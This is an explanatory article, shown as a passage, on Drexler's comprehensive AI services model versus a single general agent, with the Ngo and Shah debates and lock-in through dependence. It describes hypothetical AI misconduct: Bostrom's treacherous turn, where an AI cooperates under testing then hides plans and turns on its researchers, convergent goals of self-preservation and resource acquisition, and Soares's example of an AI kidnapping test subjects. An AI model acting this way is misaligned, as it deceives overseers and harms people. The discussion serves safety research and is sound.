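# Comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general agent, and the risk of lock-in through dependence on them

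## AI as one agent or as many services

Comprehensive AI services is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to do every task that people do. The engineer K. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, a large and growing collection of AI systems is generally capable as a whole, but each system does a bounded job and none has to be generally intelligent. Earlier writing on very advanced AI had typically assumed one powerful agent, acting in the world to reach a goal. An agent with the wrong goal might take control away from people. With a collection of services, people might stay in charge but come to rely on the services so heavily that they could not give them up.

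### One task, done in two ways

A hospital that wants to find new cancer drugs could give the whole job to one AI agent, telling it to cure cancer and letting it decide how. The agent would read the literature, choose research directions, order equipment, run experiments, recruit patients and spend money until it had a cure. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar task to show how much an instruction can leave out. In a passage that Drexler quotes, Soares imagines a superintelligent system with orders to cure cancer without harming the human. Those orders do not rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people to use as test subjects. The system could do all of this without malice, because more laboratories and test subjects mean more research.

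The hospital could instead use many systems. One proposes molecules, another predicts which of them are toxic, a third designs experiments and a fourth analyses the results. Each stops after returning its result. A coordinating system passes work between them, and people decide which projects to fund, when trials on patients may begin and who receives the treatment. Drexler works through biomedical research in roughly this way. He observes that even a single new therapy draws on many kinds of expertise, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating the entire field as one task for one generic system to learn. Law, regulation and institutional rules already require human oversight of animal experiments and clinical use, so he treats oversight as part of the task. AI could make this oversight more effective, for instance by describing how a research proposal would affect people.

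Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had read drafts of Drexler's work, doubted that the time limit on each system really makes the difference. He said so in the comments under a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A planning service asked for a plan to cure cancer could finish on time and hand over one document, but the plan could still involve deceiving people or even killing everyone. Shah replied that a danger inside a plan seemed easier to find and fix than a danger inside the planner, though he admitted that he could not fully say why. Dai accepted that a human reader could reject a bad plan, but he was thinking of a builder in a hurry who removes the reader and has machines carry out the service's plans directly. So the second version of the hospital's project owes much of its safety to the people in it, and would lose that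 safety if the hospital took them out to save time.

### The picture Drexler wrote against

The idea of AI as a single general agent comes from a line of thought that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes human-level machine intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. He does not expect progress to stop there, and compares the human level to a station that a train may pass without slowing down.

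His reason goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result of repeating this step an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

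Bostrom's argument depends on how far the leading system gets ahead of everyone else. He calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is "sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). A system with such a lead could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Two reasons given for expecting this are that an AI would avoid many of the inefficiencies that hold human organisations back, and that the considerations that might stop a human group from seizing power would restrain an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) lays out these arguments and disputes them, arguing that the leader may never get far enough ahead.

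Two further claims concern what the agent would do with its power. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good aims. He also argues that many different goals would give an agent the same "convergent instrumental goals": to keep itself running, to improve its own thinking and to acquire resources. These explain why even a harmless-sounding goal could bring an agent into conflict with people. The Oxford Martin School's description of *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the human position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

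Good behaviour in tests would not prove that an AI is safe either. In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines researchers who test a self-improving AI in a closed environment. The AI cooperates, and does so more as it grows more capable. The researchers release it, and it turns on them once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. It can happen even if the AI did not plan to deceive anyone from the start. An AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy will at first give helpful answers and earn money, because it has no better method. Later it may discover that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and hide the idea until nobody can stop it.

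Drexler objected to two assumptions about how such an agent would arise, though he did not claim that it was impossible. The first is that AI would improve itself inside a single agent, whereas AI progress comes from research and development, which people can automate piece by piece. The second is that the agent would appear in a world with no comparable AI to counter it. Here he used Bostrom's definition of a "superpower" as an ability in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. An agent with abilities that are enormous by present standards therefore has no superpower if others have similar abilities. I. J. Good's argument gives a reason to expect great capability, but dominance also requires a large gap between one agent and the rest, and whether that gap opens depends on how AI develops and who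 has access to it.

### How the 2019 report arose

Drexler came to the subject from nanotechnology, the field he is best known for. Around 1990 he discussed AI safety with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write the ideas up. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) joked that he then procrastinated for decades. He also suggested that people had come to picture advanced AI as an abstract rational agent because they had no such systems to look at and reasoned from human intelligence instead. By 2018 they could look at how developers produced AI systems and what the systems did.

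*Reframing superintelligence* began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. He also presented the ideas at OpenAI and DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, published the Docs together as its first technical report of 2019, which Oxford's record dates to 1 January. Much of the disagreement was between colleagues, as Drexler worked across the hall from Bostrom.

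Because of that origin, the report consists of 40 loosely connected sections over about 210 pages. Drexler says he made only a modest effort to harmonise the terms. Shah, who had talked with him and read earlier drafts, took the early chapters to hold the core of the model and the later ones to answer particular arguments. The report also mixes a forecast with a recommendation, since Drexler believes both that AI development is already heading towards services and that this is a safer way to proceed. If companies rush to build unified agents instead, the forecast fails, but the recommendation may matter even more.

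In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo saw a parallel with Drexler's earlier argument for developing nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing, without machines that copy themselves. In AI, too, Drexler wanted the productive capacity without a self-improving machine at the centre. Ngo was sceptical of many of the report's conclusions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more favourable in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026). He credited Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

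### The basic terms

Drexler abbreviated his model as CAIS. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, uses the same abbreviation, so "services model" is the clearer name.

A service, in Shah's wording, "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". These limits apply to the task, so the system can still know a great deal. Drexler's standard example is translation. A translator does better work if it understands history, chemistry and human motives. A machine translator could know more about all of these than any person does, but it would still only translate text from one language into another.

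Drexler grants that "agent" has no sharp definition, but he is inclined to use the word for a system that plans, interacts with the world and is easiest to understand as pursuing goals. A self-driving car is an agent by that standard. It is also a service, since its job ends once it has taken a passenger to an address. The services model can therefore include many agents, but it does without a unified agent, meaning one AI system that is competent in all domains and pursues open-ended goals over time.

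A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can apply to many tasks by giving it instructions or training it further. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. In January 2019, before such models were common, the typical AI product was a separate system for translation, speech recognition or image recognition. General-purpose models don't show that either side of the argument is right. The hospital could use one to summarise research papers, which is a service. It could also give the same model tools, a memory and a standing instruction to advance the cancer programme, which would create something much closer to a unified agent.

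An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other systems and combines the results. In the hospital, it sends each promising molecule on for toxicity checks and decides which experiment comes next. Drexler treats coordination as one more service. Ngo thinks the orchestrator, which he calls an "overseer", may be more than that, because it would need a broad understanding of the world to combine other systems well on unfamiliar tasks, and might have to work for arbitrarily long periods to carry out complex plans. An overseer with goals of its own could use all the other services to pursue them.

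### Three meanings of lock-in

People use "lock-in" for at least three different conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Supplier lock-in is dependence on one provider. For example, a hospital might build its records and procedures around one company's drug-research service, so that moving to a rival would cost more than the hospital would gain. Economists call the expense of moving a switching cost. Rules that require companies to let customers take their data elsewhere can lower it.

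Such rules would not help a hospital that can no longer do the research without AI. Even if it can choose among ten suppliers, it may have no chemists left who could do the work. Dependence in this sense comes from losing skills, staff and equipment. A hospital can protect itself by maintaining fallback capacity, which means keeping people, tools and procedures ready in case a service fails or its owner withdraws it.

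Long-run lock-in means that some feature of the world as a whole, such as who holds power or which values prevail, becomes fixed for centuries or longer. This could happen without any dependence on services, for example if Bostrom's agent seized power by force. Dependence can also exist without long-run lock-in. Modern cities cannot function without electricity, but their citizens can still change their government. Anyone who fears that dependence on AI services will lead to long-run lock-in therefore has to explain how it would do so.

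### Four positions and the questions between them

Four positions run through the debate:

- Drexler holds that services can cover every task, including the building of new services, before anyone builds a unified agent, and that such an agent would then offer little extra value.
- Ngo holds that unified agents would eventually overtake systems of services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves.
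- Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025, hold that people could lose their influence over society irreversibly through many small steps of handing work to AI.
- The view that reliance on services would stay reversible also has a defender in Drexler, at least for high-level decisions, since he expects leaders to keep their authority, choose among options that AI systems prepare, and revise their strategies as circumstances change.

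These positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system exists. Shah likewise expected services to come first, but he expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. One can also accept both Drexler's view of the technology and Kulveit and colleagues' view of where it leads.

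Much of the disagreement concerns four questions. The first is whether a combination of specialised systems can perform as well as one general system, especially on work that does not divide neatly into parts. The second is whether safety limits on each service still hold for the collection as a whole. The third is how strongly competition pushes people to hand important decisions to AI. A hospital, company or army that keeps people in charge of these decisions may fall behind a rival that does not. Drexler thinks this pressure is strong where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence, and weak in long-term strategy. The fourth is whether people who have come to rely on AI services could go back to doing the work themselves, and what they would lose by doing so.

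## How narrow services could together do every task

A narrow AI service such as a machine translator cannot design a drug trial. Adding more services extends the range of tasks that AI can do, but any fixed set of services will leave some tasks out. Drexler argues that developing new AI systems is also a task that services can do. A collection of services that can produce whatever service is missing has no fixed limit. His argument begins with AI research, because that is where new AI systems come from.

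### Automating AI research piece by piece

Drexler puts the argument in three steps:

- Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
- The parts of AI research that machines do not yet do are human tasks.
- Advances in AI will therefore let people automate and speed up all of AI research, a little at a time.

Drexler's argument starts from the premise that AI will eventually be able to do every human task, which he labels as an assumption. Anyone who doubts it can reject the conclusion. But I. J. Good and Bostrom started from much the same assumption when they wrote about an intelligence explosion. Drexler thinks it leads to rapid progress by a more ordinary route.

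AI research consists of many technical jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that is competent at everything. By 2017 researchers had already used AI methods to automate parts of this work, finding better designs for neural networks, better rules for adjusting a network as it trains, and better hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers normally choose before training starts. In his 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters would require human judgment. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a method that chose hyperparameters better than people did.

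People still had to decide what these automated searches should search through, and in 2019 Drexler expected that to continue for some time. He thought partial automation would still matter a great deal because it lets researchers test their ideas faster. If a project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing, the project then takes about ten days, a tenfold speedup. Making the automated part even faster would add almost nothing, so any further large gain would require automating some of the remaining ten days of human work.

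Better AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Drexler calls this recursive improvement, as is usual, but denies that it requires a machine that improves itself. For example, one system might design a better chip, and another might use that chip to search for better network designs. Engineers could then use the best design to train a replacement for the first system. Each step would improve the technology without any system changing its own workings.

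He also argues that a self-improving agent would be harder to build than an automated research process, because the agent would have to do everything the process does within a single system that acts on its own. Developers who had the technology for such an agent could also use it immediately to speed up their ordinary research. This is a good reason to expect automated research to come first, but a weaker reason to expect developers to keep its parts separate afterwards, since an agent that is hard to build today may be easy to build once research is fast.

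Readers have sometimes taken Drexler to claim less than this. In his 2019 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a future in which human researchers still apply the insights and build the new systems. He thought that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. But Drexler himself treats nearly complete automation as the natural result of taking advanced AI seriously.

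Drexler later updated the argument in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay for his newsletter AI Prospects. He gives an example from before the deep learning boom, when researchers worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting each new family of neural networks, which was slow and led to mistakes. Software such as Theano automated the mathematics, which let many more people build networks. He adds that removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain, but removing all of them would bring a revolution.

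The essay also accounts for language models, which can write code, use tools, help to train other models and understand what a person is asking for. In 2019, Drexler had listed several of these abilities as jobs for different services. He now grants that language models have a "more integrated kind of generality", but he does not think his argument depends on it. Coordinating tools is itself a task, so a set of tools can be general even if each one is limited.

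### Building a system and using it

AI developers can separate learning a task from doing it, whereas a person does both with the same brain, often at the same time. Developers can train a system, test it and release a fixed version for customers to use. Drexler's model relies on this separation, because it allows a powerful AI development process to produce systems that don't change themselves.

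He thinks the word "intelligence" hides the difference between the ability to learn and the ability to do things. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she cannot yet do much. They call an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems, and they would still do so if a drug stopped him from forming new long-term memories. Good and Bostrom defined very advanced machines by what they can do. Readers who think of human intelligence may assume that such a machine must also keep learning, and so keep changing in ways that are hard to predict.

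Drexler contrasts people and AI systems on four points:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and doing | Go together | Can be separate |
| Experience | Individual, one event after another | Pooled from many copies at once |
| Learning on the job | Unavoidable | Optional |
| Passing on a skill | Teaching and study | Copying software |

Self-driving cars show why a company might separate developing a service from running it for purely commercial reasons. If each car learned only from its own trips, it would have to encounter every unusual hazard itself. The company can instead pool the whole fleet's experience, train and test one driving program centrally, and send it to every car. With 1,000 cars, it gathers a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost is a thousandth of the total. Similarly, a translation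 service does not have to include the systems used to build translators, and its developer can use far more computing power on training than any single translation would justify.

Developers can keep a system's learning separate from its use, and often have good reasons to, but they have to maintain that separation on purpose. A released system can still learn if it can write to a memory or look up a subject in the middle of a task. Even with a fixed program, an agent with a good library might learn about a field by reading, though its developers never trained it for that field.

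### The service of developing new services

Suppose a hospital wants a system to plan night shifts on its wards, and none exists. In Drexler's model, the hospital asks for one. A service interprets the request and asks what the staff would consider a fair rota. Other services suggest designs, build a trial version and test it. The hospital tries it out, and further services monitor it, collect complaints and prepare the next version. The services that produced the rota planner are then ready for the next request.

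Drexler holds that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services that includes the service of developing new services has that ability, even if no single service does. In his talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He chose a different word because people who say AGI tend to mean an agent.

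In the report he makes this equivalence part of the definition, since services that could not do every task a unified agent could do would not be comprehensive. He writes that anyone who disagrees has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as unworkable. So nobody can refute the model by naming a task that services would miss. But the definition does not show that anyone can build such services, or that they would work as well and as cheaply as an agent.

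In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind drew a simple version of the model as a diagram. In it, one service might supply a model of the world, another a plan and another a decision. Each service has limited resources and its own short-term objective, and the output of one can be the input of another. They added that the full model also allows services to develop and train other services. Their diagrams treat a system as an agent that makes decisions to reach a goal. They could treat each service this way, but they found that the collection as a whole did not fit naturally.

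Alexander explains the same idea with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun separately. He sees no more reason to build one AI that both translates and plays the board game Go than to build one machine that does all three jobs.

However, he doubted that all mental work separates so easily. A government planning its defence against a nuclear attack, for example, has few past cases for an AI to train on. Human planners rely on common sense, which comes from knowing something about thousands of subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler agrees that such work may need a system with a broad model of the world and the ability to learn as it goes, but still regards that system as a service. This is consistent, because Drexler limits a service's task, not its knowledge. But some "narrow" services would then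 be narrow only in the job they do, and would contain much of what people usually mean by general intelligence.

### Matching tasks to services

A collection of millions of services needs a way to find the right one for each task. Drexler suggests a technique already common in deep learning. A neural network can turn a picture, a sentence or a product into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training gives similar things vectors that point in similar directions. Drexler would represent tasks and services as vectors in one shared space, with each service near the tasks it does well. To match a new task, the system would compute the task's vector and look for the nearest service.

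The most common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a task vector *t* and a service vector *s* with two numbers each, it is

cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t*₁*s*₁ + *t*₂*s*₂) / (|*t*| |*s*|),

where |*t*| and |*s*| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If all vectors have length 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only the top matters.

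In an invented example, a hospital has three services: a toxicity predictor at (1, 0), a summariser of research papers at (0.6, 0.8) and a translator at (0, 1). All the vectors have length 1, and the hospital accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.9. A chemist asks for a list of the toxic effects that a paper reports, and a ward manager asks for a plan of the night shifts.

| Task | Toxicity predictor (1, 0) | Paper summariser (0.6, 0.8) | Translator (0, 1) |
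|---|---|---|---|
| List the toxic effects in a paper (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Plan the night shifts (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The chemist's request goes to the summariser, because their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The ward manager's request is closest to the translator, but their similarity of 0.60 is below the cut-off, so the request goes to the services that build new services. They add a rota planner at (−0.8, 0.6). If someone later wants to schedule the operating theatres, a task with vector (−0.6, 0.8), the hospital can use the rota planner at once, because the similarity is 0.96.

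The translator scores 0.80 on this last task, although translation has little to do with scheduling. The score is high partly because the example uses only two dimensions, where many vectors point in similar directions by chance. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, so a high similarity is much less likely to be accidental.

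Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a task that no service can do falls into a gap. He describes several ways to fill a gap, and the later ones take more resources. If a nearby service almost fits, developers can train it further. If none does, they can use metalearning, in which a system has learned how to learn new tasks and needs only the data and computing time for this one. For the hardest cases, AI research services would search for new network designs, training methods and data. The first customer has to wait for the new service to be developed, but later customers find it ready. Because new services can be added as needed, it also matters less whether any single model is broad.

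Finding the services nearest a task looks like the easier part of matching. Drexler cites a search method that finds the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million within milliseconds on one processor, and the Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But choosing who should do a job is harder than recommending a product. A service's nearness to a task is useful only if it predicts good work, so someone has to measure how well services perform on many tasks and train the vectors on the results, as Drexler suggests. He also says that the picture of tiles would still be useful if engineers found a better way than vectors to match tasks to services.

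He finds further support in a translation network that Google researchers built in 2017. It contained thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts specialised in different features of language. This shows that dividing the labour can help even in a task that looks like a single whole. But the experts were parts of one network, and no engineer had chosen their specialities, so the case is weaker evidence about separate services with boundaries that people have drawn.

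Matching also doesn't show how to break up a large job. "Find a drug for this cancer" is not near any one service, so something has to split it into hundreds of smaller requests. Drexler gives this work to orchestrators, which are high-level services that delegate to narrower ones. He wrote in *AI Prospects* in June 2025 that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". If so, much of the generality that the model seems to spread over many services will be in the orchestrators.

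### Two worked cases: translation and biomedical research

Translation is the best example for Drexler's argument. A translation system takes in one string of characters and returns another, and its task then ends, however much knowledge of the world it has. Developers who train it for both quality and efficiency also penalise it for using computing power on anything else. Likewise, the task of a system that develops translation systems ends when it delivers one.

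Drexler points out that developers specify translation indirectly, through the examples they train on, the score they try to improve and the resources they allow, and have never had to define it formally. He describes a Google system that learned 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than an earlier model used for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning had similar vectors inside the system, whatever their language, so it had learned something like a shared representation of meaning even though its task was still translation.

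Translation suits a narrow service better than most work does. A translation service can learn from millions of existing translations, handle one text at a time, and do its job without acting in the world. Drexler himself calls it an open question how many other tasks share these features.

Biomedical research is a much harder case, because it lasts for years and involves laboratories, money and patients. Drexler starts from the roles that people already fill. Scientists develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems. Managers allocate resources, and competitors and reviewers criticise their proposals. Physicians treat patients, while regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the field. He expects developers to automate the technical and managerial tasks one by one. A hospital could start by automating only the analysis of its experiments, without waiting for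 a machine that understands all of medicine.

The hospital would also not have to define human welfare for its AI systems. A toxicity predictor needs information about which molecules harm cells, and a service that designs trials needs the rules for trials. People make the broader judgments when they choose what to fund and permit. Drexler expects continuing safety research to show which arrangements of such systems are safe, and does not claim that all of them would be.

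The case depends on medical research dividing up for machines roughly as it does for people. Drexler thinks it would, because the divisions come from the work itself. Organic chemistry and financial management, for example, have little knowledge in common, so a system that did both would still need one part for each. The manager who coordinates them needs only a limited share of what each specialist knows. This argument is convincing for chemistry and finance, but less so for a discovery that depends on noticing a link between two fields, since a coordinator who knows only a little of each could easily miss it.

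### What a unified agent would add

If services can do all this, Drexler sees little reason to build a unified agent. He addresses two arguments that such agents are unavoidable. The first is that AI which improves AI must become an agent, which his account of automated research is meant to answer. The second is that an agent would be too useful for people to resist building. He replies that people value AI for particular results, such as a self-driving car, a proof of a theorem or a spacecraft design. Since services could deliver these results, he argues, agents "offer no compelling value".

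The claim is about the extra value of an agent in a world that already has comprehensive services. An agent could be enormously useful by today's standards and still add little in that world. Drexler also limits the claim to the motives of profit, military advantage and human welfare. He accepts that scientific curiosity and the long-standing wish to build a humanlike machine will draw people towards agents whether or not they need them.

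Drexler concedes that services that can build any AI system can also build a unified agent, and so make one easier to build. Because so many people want to build one, he thinks that someone probably will "unless actively prevented". He also sees no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents, and describes the agent as a possible branch off the path that leads to services. He hopes that highly capable services will exist by the time someone builds such an agent, and will help people keep it under control.

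The benefit and cost of building an agent would therefore fall together. If the cost falls faster, more people will build agents even though each agent adds less. Agents could therefore become common even if Drexler's argument about value is entirely correct. Alexander also had a more basic doubt. He thought that an AI that only gives people plans would get less done than an agent that carries them out, and that this difference would create pressure to build the agent. He wrote that Drexler disagreed and that he did not understand why.

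### Forecast and advice

Drexler calls it fortunate that his description of AI development matches his advice, because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that does not slow them down. Guidelines could then recommend that companies continue doing what already suits them, which is building for a particular task, testing the parts, and keeping the development process separate from the product.

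What companies build and what their customers pay for can confirm or refute the description, but the advice depends on whether services are safer than a unified agent and perform nearly as well. Both are stronger than the claim that services could do every task, which may be true even if no company chooses to work that way.

The advice is also easiest to follow when it is least needed. Companies will build services without guidelines if services are cheaper and better than agents. But if an agent would earn more, guidelines would have to hold companies back, and Drexler could no longer count on the industry to choose services on its own. He says that people will probably build unified agents unless someone prevents it, which suggests that at some point his description of AI development will no longer hold and the outcome will depend on whether companies follow his advice.

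### Intelligence as a resource

In January 2026, Drexler drew together two years of essays in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, also written for AI Prospects. By "hypercapable" he means a world that can use AI to design, produce and deploy complex systems on a very large scale. The essay opens by claiming that "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He describes today's AI as a pool of different models that people copy, combine and use in thousands of roles, and he no longer relies on the picture of many separate, specialised programs.

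He organises these roles in the way that human institutions organise large projects. No single person understood every part of the spacecraft that reached the Moon, and no single mind controlled the work. For a hospital's cancer programme, his scheme would have four parts:

- **Planning:** Several AI models propose competing research plans and criticise one another's proposals.
- **Choice:** The hospital's directors choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs.
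- **Execution:** Specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, each with a defined authority and budget.
- **Review:** Assessments of the results go back to the planners and directors, who can change the methods and also the aims.

In 2019 Drexler expected specialisation to follow largely from the nature of the tasks and the pressure for efficiency. In this scheme, the boundaries come mainly from how people assign authority. The same general-purpose model could draft a plan in one role and criticise it in another, as long as the institution keeps the two roles apart. The scheme therefore depends less on narrow systems outperforming broad ones at their tasks and more on institutions maintaining the divisions.

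Drexler believes that developers have been moving toward the approach he describes. He cites the spread of systems that combine several components and the growing importance of orchestration. This trend supports the idea that AI can work as an organised collection. It is weaker evidence against unified agents, because someone can also give such a collection an open-ended goal and leave it running. Drexler grants that people may build such agents. He presents the framework as a set of options and says he is not predicting which future will happen. The choice between plans is the only one of the four parts that he expressly assigns to people.

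## The case that a unified agent would win

Drexler's claim that a unified agent would add little value assumes that services could do the same work about as well. In his 2019 *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo doubted that they could do so and also stay safe. He argued that it is harder to make sure a service is safe as it becomes more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

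Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples buys one service that can plan and run an entire cancer programme. That service needs most of a unified agent's knowledge and foresight, so the hospital has much the same reasons to worry about it. If the hospital buys a thousand small services instead, it can test each one easily, but a rival with a single agent may finish first. There could still be a middle range, in which services are weak enough to check and strong enough to combine well. Whether that range exists depends on how much performance is lost when a job is divided. Rohin Shah defended parts of Drexler's model against Ngo, but both took this question to be the crux.

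Some arguments for the unified agent are about capability, that it would do the work better, while others are about incentives, that people would have reasons to build one even if services worked just as well. Tests that give both designs the same task and budget provide evidence about capability, and what companies build and customers pay for is evidence about incentives. An agent that lost every test could still attract builders, and a law could keep a more capable one off the market.

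### Evolution or engineering as the guide

Ngo started from the observation that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and humans are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. He thought advanced AI would probably be similar, especially if AI progress comes from a partly random search using a great deal of computing power, like evolution, rather than from careful design. Humans also learned by interacting fairly freely with the world, and many researchers in 2019 hoped to train AI agents the same way in simulated worlds. A company could sell such agents as services, but their training would not have given them the limits that Drexler's model relies on.

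Shah thought the history of technology was a better guide than evolution, and new technologies have come out of ordinary research and development. Ngo answered that no earlier technology had been a distributed system able to do every human task, so there was no close historical precedent for services either. Shah gave evolution some weight and did not argue the point further.

Both precedents are loose analogies, so neither is strong evidence. Language models have since weakened one part of Ngo's case. They acquired broad knowledge of the world by predicting text, before anyone trained them to act in it, so general knowledge does not require a humanlike history of acting and learning. However, developers can still train such a model to act afterwards.

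### Work that does not divide

Ngo gave the post he was writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to another that wrote essays.

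Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does and what the parts send to one another. Engineers had already seen end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole path from raw input to final output, outperform such designs. Ngo thought this happened because people are not smart enough to know what the best internal structures look like. Drexler could drop the requirement and let training decide what each service does, but then the word "service" would mean very little. One could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be dangerous in all the usual ways.

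Drexler asked in his report what it would mean to train a fully general system end to end. Such training needs an input, an output and a score. Translation has one of each, but a system that drives cars, holds conversations and does AI research has many, and there is no obvious way for it to learn them all well as one task. Training for a single task also leaves gaps. A driving system rarely encounters a child chasing a ball, which is a common sight in playgrounds, so it would benefit from a separate model of human behaviour trained on many settings.

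In emails to Shah, Drexler added that an agent's ability to combine its skills must come from some mechanism, and that developers could use the same mechanism to connect services. Services could exchange vectors that people cannot read, and developers could jointly train services that often work together. He again argued that most subjects have little to do with one another, so he expected few direct links between services.

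Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited. He thought that, given enough data, computing power and model size, a single opaque system would outperform a transparent collection of services on any task. He limited this claim to situations like those in the training data, and expected the structured collection to handle unfamiliar ones better.

About two years later he refined the claim. A single system needs more data and computing power for harder tasks, so at any given time structured systems would do the hardest ones. As resources grew, single systems would take over those tasks, and people would start using structured systems for even harder ones. He expected this to continue until AI reached human level or slightly beyond, and did not know what would happen after that. On this account, Drexler could be right about the most advanced work at any given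 time, even though single systems would eventually take over each task.

Drexler's proposal to connect services through unreadable vectors and joint training answers the argument about performance. But Shah pointed out that the more closely developers integrate services, the harder it becomes to tell what information a service has or whether it is misbehaving. A collection of services that matched a unified system's performance this way would lose some of the transparency that made it attractive.

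How much tasks overlap is at least partly an empirical question. One reader of Shah's summary proposed connecting the internal layers of two networks, one that plays a Mario game and one that translates Greek, and checking whether the trained networks use the connections. Measuring whole systems against each other tests the case for a unified agent more directly, because a modest overlap between tasks might not make merging the systems worth the trouble.

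### Shared faculties and quick learning

Even if tasks can be divided, people use most of the same mental faculties for most of them. If many services need similar faculties, Ngo argued, it would probably be more efficient to unify them in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. He thought the result would be the kind of general system people had worried about from the start, rather than a service. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) wrote that the services model "dramatically underrates the importance of general intelligence" and the gains from making single models larger.

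Drexler replied to Ngo's post that the AI services model is a way of thinking about how to implement general intelligence, not a substitute for it. He agreed that large language models should change people's expectations, but he was not persuaded that a whole society's knowledge and skills had to end up in "an undifferentiated blob of computation".

Drexler had already accepted in 2019 that many services can use the same well-tested component for vision or language. Ngo's efficiency argument is a good reason to share knowledge and abilities, but it does not show that the systems sharing them should also have a single goal.

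Drexler also thought that efficiency favors narrow systems over broad ones, as in translation. He wrote that components built for one bounded task would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument holds when developers train a system separately for a task. It is weaker when they first train one broad model and then adapt it, because the model is already broad before they adapt it.

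Quick learning is a harder problem for the services model. A new researcher on the hospital's cancer team can become useful within weeks at work that nobody had described in advance. In Drexler's model, other services would have to recognise the gap and develop something to fill it. Shah admitted that he did not understand well how people quickly become good at work in a new field, and he suspected that the classic fears about AI agents were really about this ability. A system with this ability would do best where the work changes faster than developers can produce new services. But a system can learn quickly without having a long-term goal, so a service could use the ability for one job and then stop.

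### Systems that choose what to do and what to learn

A separate argument for agents began as a reply to an older safety proposal. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays routes but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would outcompete tools economically and be more intelligent.

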